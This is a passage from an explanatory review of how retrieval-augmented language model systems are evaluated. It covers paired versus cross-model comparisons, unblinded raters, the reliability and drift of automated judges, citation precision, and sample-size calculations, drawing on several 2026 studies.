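Across the five models, accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.80) and the hallucination rate fell from 42% to 4%. The two strongest models gained little, and their intervals include zero. The scale's upper limit may be part of the reason, because a model that starts at 4.18 can gain at most 0.82. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek achieved only 37% and 39% of their possible gain, compared with 52% to 59% for the other three.

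The gain from retrieval also depends on the questions. On 25 further questions taken from the guideline's recommendations, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points, as much as Mistral did, and GPT-5 gained 0.64. These questions probably required details that even a strong model had not learned.

Comparing each model with itself, with and without retrieval, made a large difference. In an earlier round, the researchers had compared a GPT-5 system that had the guideline with models that did not, including the four open models in the table. Such a comparison can mislead because it mixes the effect of retrieval with differences between the models. In the judge's later scores, GPT-5 with retrieval scored 0.83 points above the average of the four open models without it, but only 0.30 points of that difference came from retrieval. The other 0.53 points were GPT-5's lead when none of the models had sources.

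For one model, DeepSeek, the researchers added an oracle arm that supplied the right section of the guideline. This arm scored 4.96, which was 0.88 points higher than DeepSeek without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval raised the score by 0.36 points, leaving a gap of 0.52. The search worked fairly well, since the top five passages contained 92% of the reference sections. The other passages may have distracted the model, or the retrieved passage may have held only part of the section. An arm that supplied irrelevant passages would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

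Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval was almost certain to improve scores, because the same guideline supplied both the passages and the reference answers. An unaided model that followed another country's guideline could lose points for sound advice. The hallucination rate also depends heavily on how raters apply the definition. In the earlier round, the experts flagged hallucinations in 1.3% to 10% of the open models' unaided answers, whereas the judge later flagged 26% to 64%.

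Retrieval shortened the answers from 484 words to 264 on average, and shorter answers tended to score slightly higher. But this does not explain the gain, which was still 0.48 points (0.22 to 0.73) after adjustment for length. The adjusted figure probably understates the effect of retrieval because it leaves out any benefit of the shortening.

### Raters who can tell the arms apart

Three surgeons also scored the answers. Software deleted all citations and any mention of supplied documents to hide which answers had used retrieval. When the researchers then asked the surgeons to guess whether the model had had access to the guideline for each answer, the surgeons were right in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses, compared with 50% expected by chance.

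The surgeons' scores rose by 0.61 points with retrieval, almost exactly as much as the judge's. But the surgeons may have expected the retrieval answers to be better and scored them accordingly. The judge's scores don't rule this out, because the researchers validated the judge by its agreement with the same surgeons. The judge may also have its own bias toward the style of retrieval answers.

Vollmer and colleagues therefore rely most on figures that software computed from the retrieval logs, such as the share of answers with a citation to the right place in the guideline. This share rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. A model without the guideline cannot cite passages from it, so the increase shows that readers can check more of the answers, but not that the answers are more accurate.

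Hiding the labels is not enough if raters can still recognise which answers used retrieval, and asking them to guess takes little effort. This could also affect Kim and colleagues' expert check of medical answers, in which retrieval made answers slightly less factual. If those raters recognised the retrieval answers and expected them to be better, the true loss in factuality would be larger than the measured one.

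Some outcomes in evidence synthesis can be measured without anyone's opinion. Software can count how many of the included studies a system listed, as Xie and colleagues did, and compare the system's pooled estimate with the published one.

### The choice of baseline

The result of a comparison also depends on how strong a version of each method the researchers choose. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways of supplying 24 research papers to Claude Opus 4.7. The first searched the papers once per question and gave the model the top five passages. In the second, the model had already rewritten the papers as a wiki of linked pages, which it browsed to find an answer. The study tested both on the same 13 questions and did not test the model unaided.

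Cochran preregistered the study, which means filing the questions, scoring rules and predictions with a public registry in advance so that the results could not influence them. Cochran acknowledges that the run with the wiki started 77 minutes before the registration, but the questions and scoring guide had already been fixed for almost two days.

After seeing the results, Cochran added a third system. It splits each question into two to five sub-questions, runs the ordinary search for each, and answers from all the passages together. The scores in the first row are the average of two LLM judges' ratings on the four questions that most required combining papers.

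| Measure | Single search | Sub-question searches | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting findings across papers (1–10) | 3.25 | 9.50 | 9.88 |
| Tokens for all 13 questions | 78,000 | 491,000 | 1,651,000 |
| Words per answer | 385 | 604 | 740 |

The wiki connected papers much better than the single search but used about 21 times as many tokens. Cochran had predicted that building the wiki would take many tokens and querying it would take few, but querying it took many. Sub-question searches closed about 94% of the gap between the single search and the wiki with less than a third of the wiki's tokens, so most of the wiki's advantage came from the weakness of the single search.

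The higher a method scored, the longer its answers were. Longer answers have more room to connect papers, so length may explain part of the difference in scores. Cochran also designed eight of the 13 questions to suit the wiki. The main result is based on only four questions, so the exact percentages mean little, but the wiki would still lead the single search if any one of the four were dropped.

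### How far to trust an automated judge

The two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer on four criteria, and their agreement varied by criterion. I measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that both judges put the answers in the same order. It was 0.81 for connecting findings, which has a countable definition (whether the answer combines at least two papers), and 0.04 for general groundedness, meaning how well the claims trace back to the sources.

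On groundedness, the two judges' scores favored different systems. GPT-5.4 gave the single search an average of 7.00 and the wiki 6.31, while Gemini gave them 8.15 and 9.69. A study with only one judge would have reported a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the judge. Four criteria are too few to prove that a countable definition improves agreement, but a team can easily measure agreement separately for each criterion.

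Cochran also used a model to check whether each cited passage supported its claim. At first, the model rated 18.9% of the single search's cited claims as supported, compared with 40.2% for the wiki. Two human annotators then labelled 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but the model's ratings matched one annotator's labels on only 54 and the other's on only 50.

The check exposed a bug in the software, which had cut off cited passages after 1,500 characters. This affected 128 of the single search's 132 cited claims and none of the wiki's, because the wiki's excerpts were short. When the scorer received the full passages, the single search's share rose to 53.8%, above the wiki's 41.5%, which reversed the ranking.

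Even the corrected scorer agreed with one annotator on only 69 of the 100 claims and with the other on only 65. Cochran had required in advance at least 70% agreement and a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.40, and the scorer failed this test against both annotators. The annotators' own labels showed no clear difference between the single search and the wiki, with 78% of the single search's claims supported and 78% or 86% of the wiki's, depending on the annotator.

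The corrected scorer rated 32.4% of the claims from the sub-question searches as supported, the lowest share of the three systems. The annotators did not check that system, so the figure only suggests that wider searching may produce weaker citations. Running the scorer twice would not have revealed the bug, because it gave the same verdict both times on 86% to 90% of claims.

A judge model's verdicts can also change over time. In *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide whether 300 answers were faithful to their passages. When it judged the same answers again on the same day, 88% of the verdicts matched. Eleven weeks later, with identical inputs, only 56% matched (kappa 0.14). GPT-4.1 agreed with its own earlier verdicts no more than chance would predict, and its later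 verdicts were far more lenient.

If a team scored its unaided arm in May and its retrieval arm in August, a change in how the judge scores could look like an effect of retrieval. The judge should score the outputs from all arms together, in random order. When the judge compares pairs, each pair should appear in both orders.

### Scoring what the system fetched or what it cited

Akarsu and colleagues also found that which system has higher precision can depend on the stage at which researchers measure it. They compared passage search with a system that follows links in a graph, using 1,132 invented requirements for aircraft software and 200 questions from MuSiQue. The graph system gave the model 11 to 15 items per question, and only 12% to 23% of these were relevant. But the model cited only three to five of them, and 48% to 65% of those were relevant.

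The graph method ranked worst in every setting when scored on everything the system fetched, but best or tied for best when scored on what the answers cited. On MuSiQue, the model received about 11 passages on average, of which two or three were relevant. It cited about two of the relevant passages and one of the eight or nine irrelevant ones.

Precision over everything fetched matters for cost and distraction, while precision over citations matters to a reader who checks the references. A passage can influence an answer without being cited. On the aircraft requirements, GPT-5.4 judged 74% of the graph system's answers faithful when a question needed one link, but only 40% when it needed three or more. The MuSiQue answers showed no such drop. Reporting only one kind of precision can favour either method, so researchers should report both.

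### How many questions

In a paired comparison, a rater picks the better answer to each question, and the sign test leaves out the ties. Let *p* be the true share of the remaining questions on which one arm wins. The number of such questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% level is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

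The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power. If raters prefer one arm 60 to 40, then

$$n = \frac{(0.980 + 0.412)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 194$$

In Rahgozar and Mortezaagha's comparison, experts preferred one arm on only 45% of the queries. The last column shows the total number of questions a team would need at that rate.

| True preference | Questions on which the arms differ | Total questions |
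|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 783 | about 1,740 |
| 60 to 40 | 194 | about 430 |
| 70 to 30 | 47 | about 105 |
| 80 to 20 | 20 | about 45 |

If the arms differ on 50 questions, a study has only about a one in four chance of detecting a 60 to 40 preference. A small study that finds no difference may therefore have missed a real one.

Asking the same question several times is a poor substitute for asking new ones. Vollmer and colleagues calculated that they needed 108 answers per model for their first comparison and counted 50 questions, asked three times each, as 150. But differences between questions accounted for 71% of the variation in accuracy. If *m* answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the information in the sample shrinks by a factor of

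$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 2 \times 0.71 = 2.42$$

The 150 answers then estimate a model's average score about as precisely as 62 independent answers would. The main differences between models remained significant when the researchers accounted for the repeated questions.

The same correlation, 0.71, makes the comparison more precise when both arms answer the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out in the difference. If σ² is the variance of the scores in each arm, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − 0.71), or 0.58σ², instead of 2σ². A study that gave each arm different questions would need about 3.4 times as many in each arm for the same precision.

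### What published studies report

These controls are uncommon in health care. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, reviewed 157 studies that appeared between January 2024 and May 2026.

| Practice | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Evaluated the search separately from the answers | 47 of 157 (30%) |
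| Checked whether the retrieved sources supported the answers | 41 of 157 (26%) |
| Tested how the system handles conflicting evidence | 9 of 157 (6%) |
| Reported agreement between human raters | 26 of the 94 that used them (28%) |
| Took steps against bias in an LLM judge | 15 of the 41 that used one (37%) |
| Evaluated the links or summaries retrieved from a graph | 11 of the 27 that used one (41%) |

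The figure for graphs is consistent with the criticism in *TRIAGE* (2026) that the usual tests of graph systems score only the final answer, never the part of the graph it came from.

Zhao and colleagues did not count how many studies included an arm without sources. They recorded what each study reported but did not assess how well it was done. They warn that researchers who score only the final answer may credit retrieval with an improvement that came from the prompt, the answer format or the evaluator's scoring.
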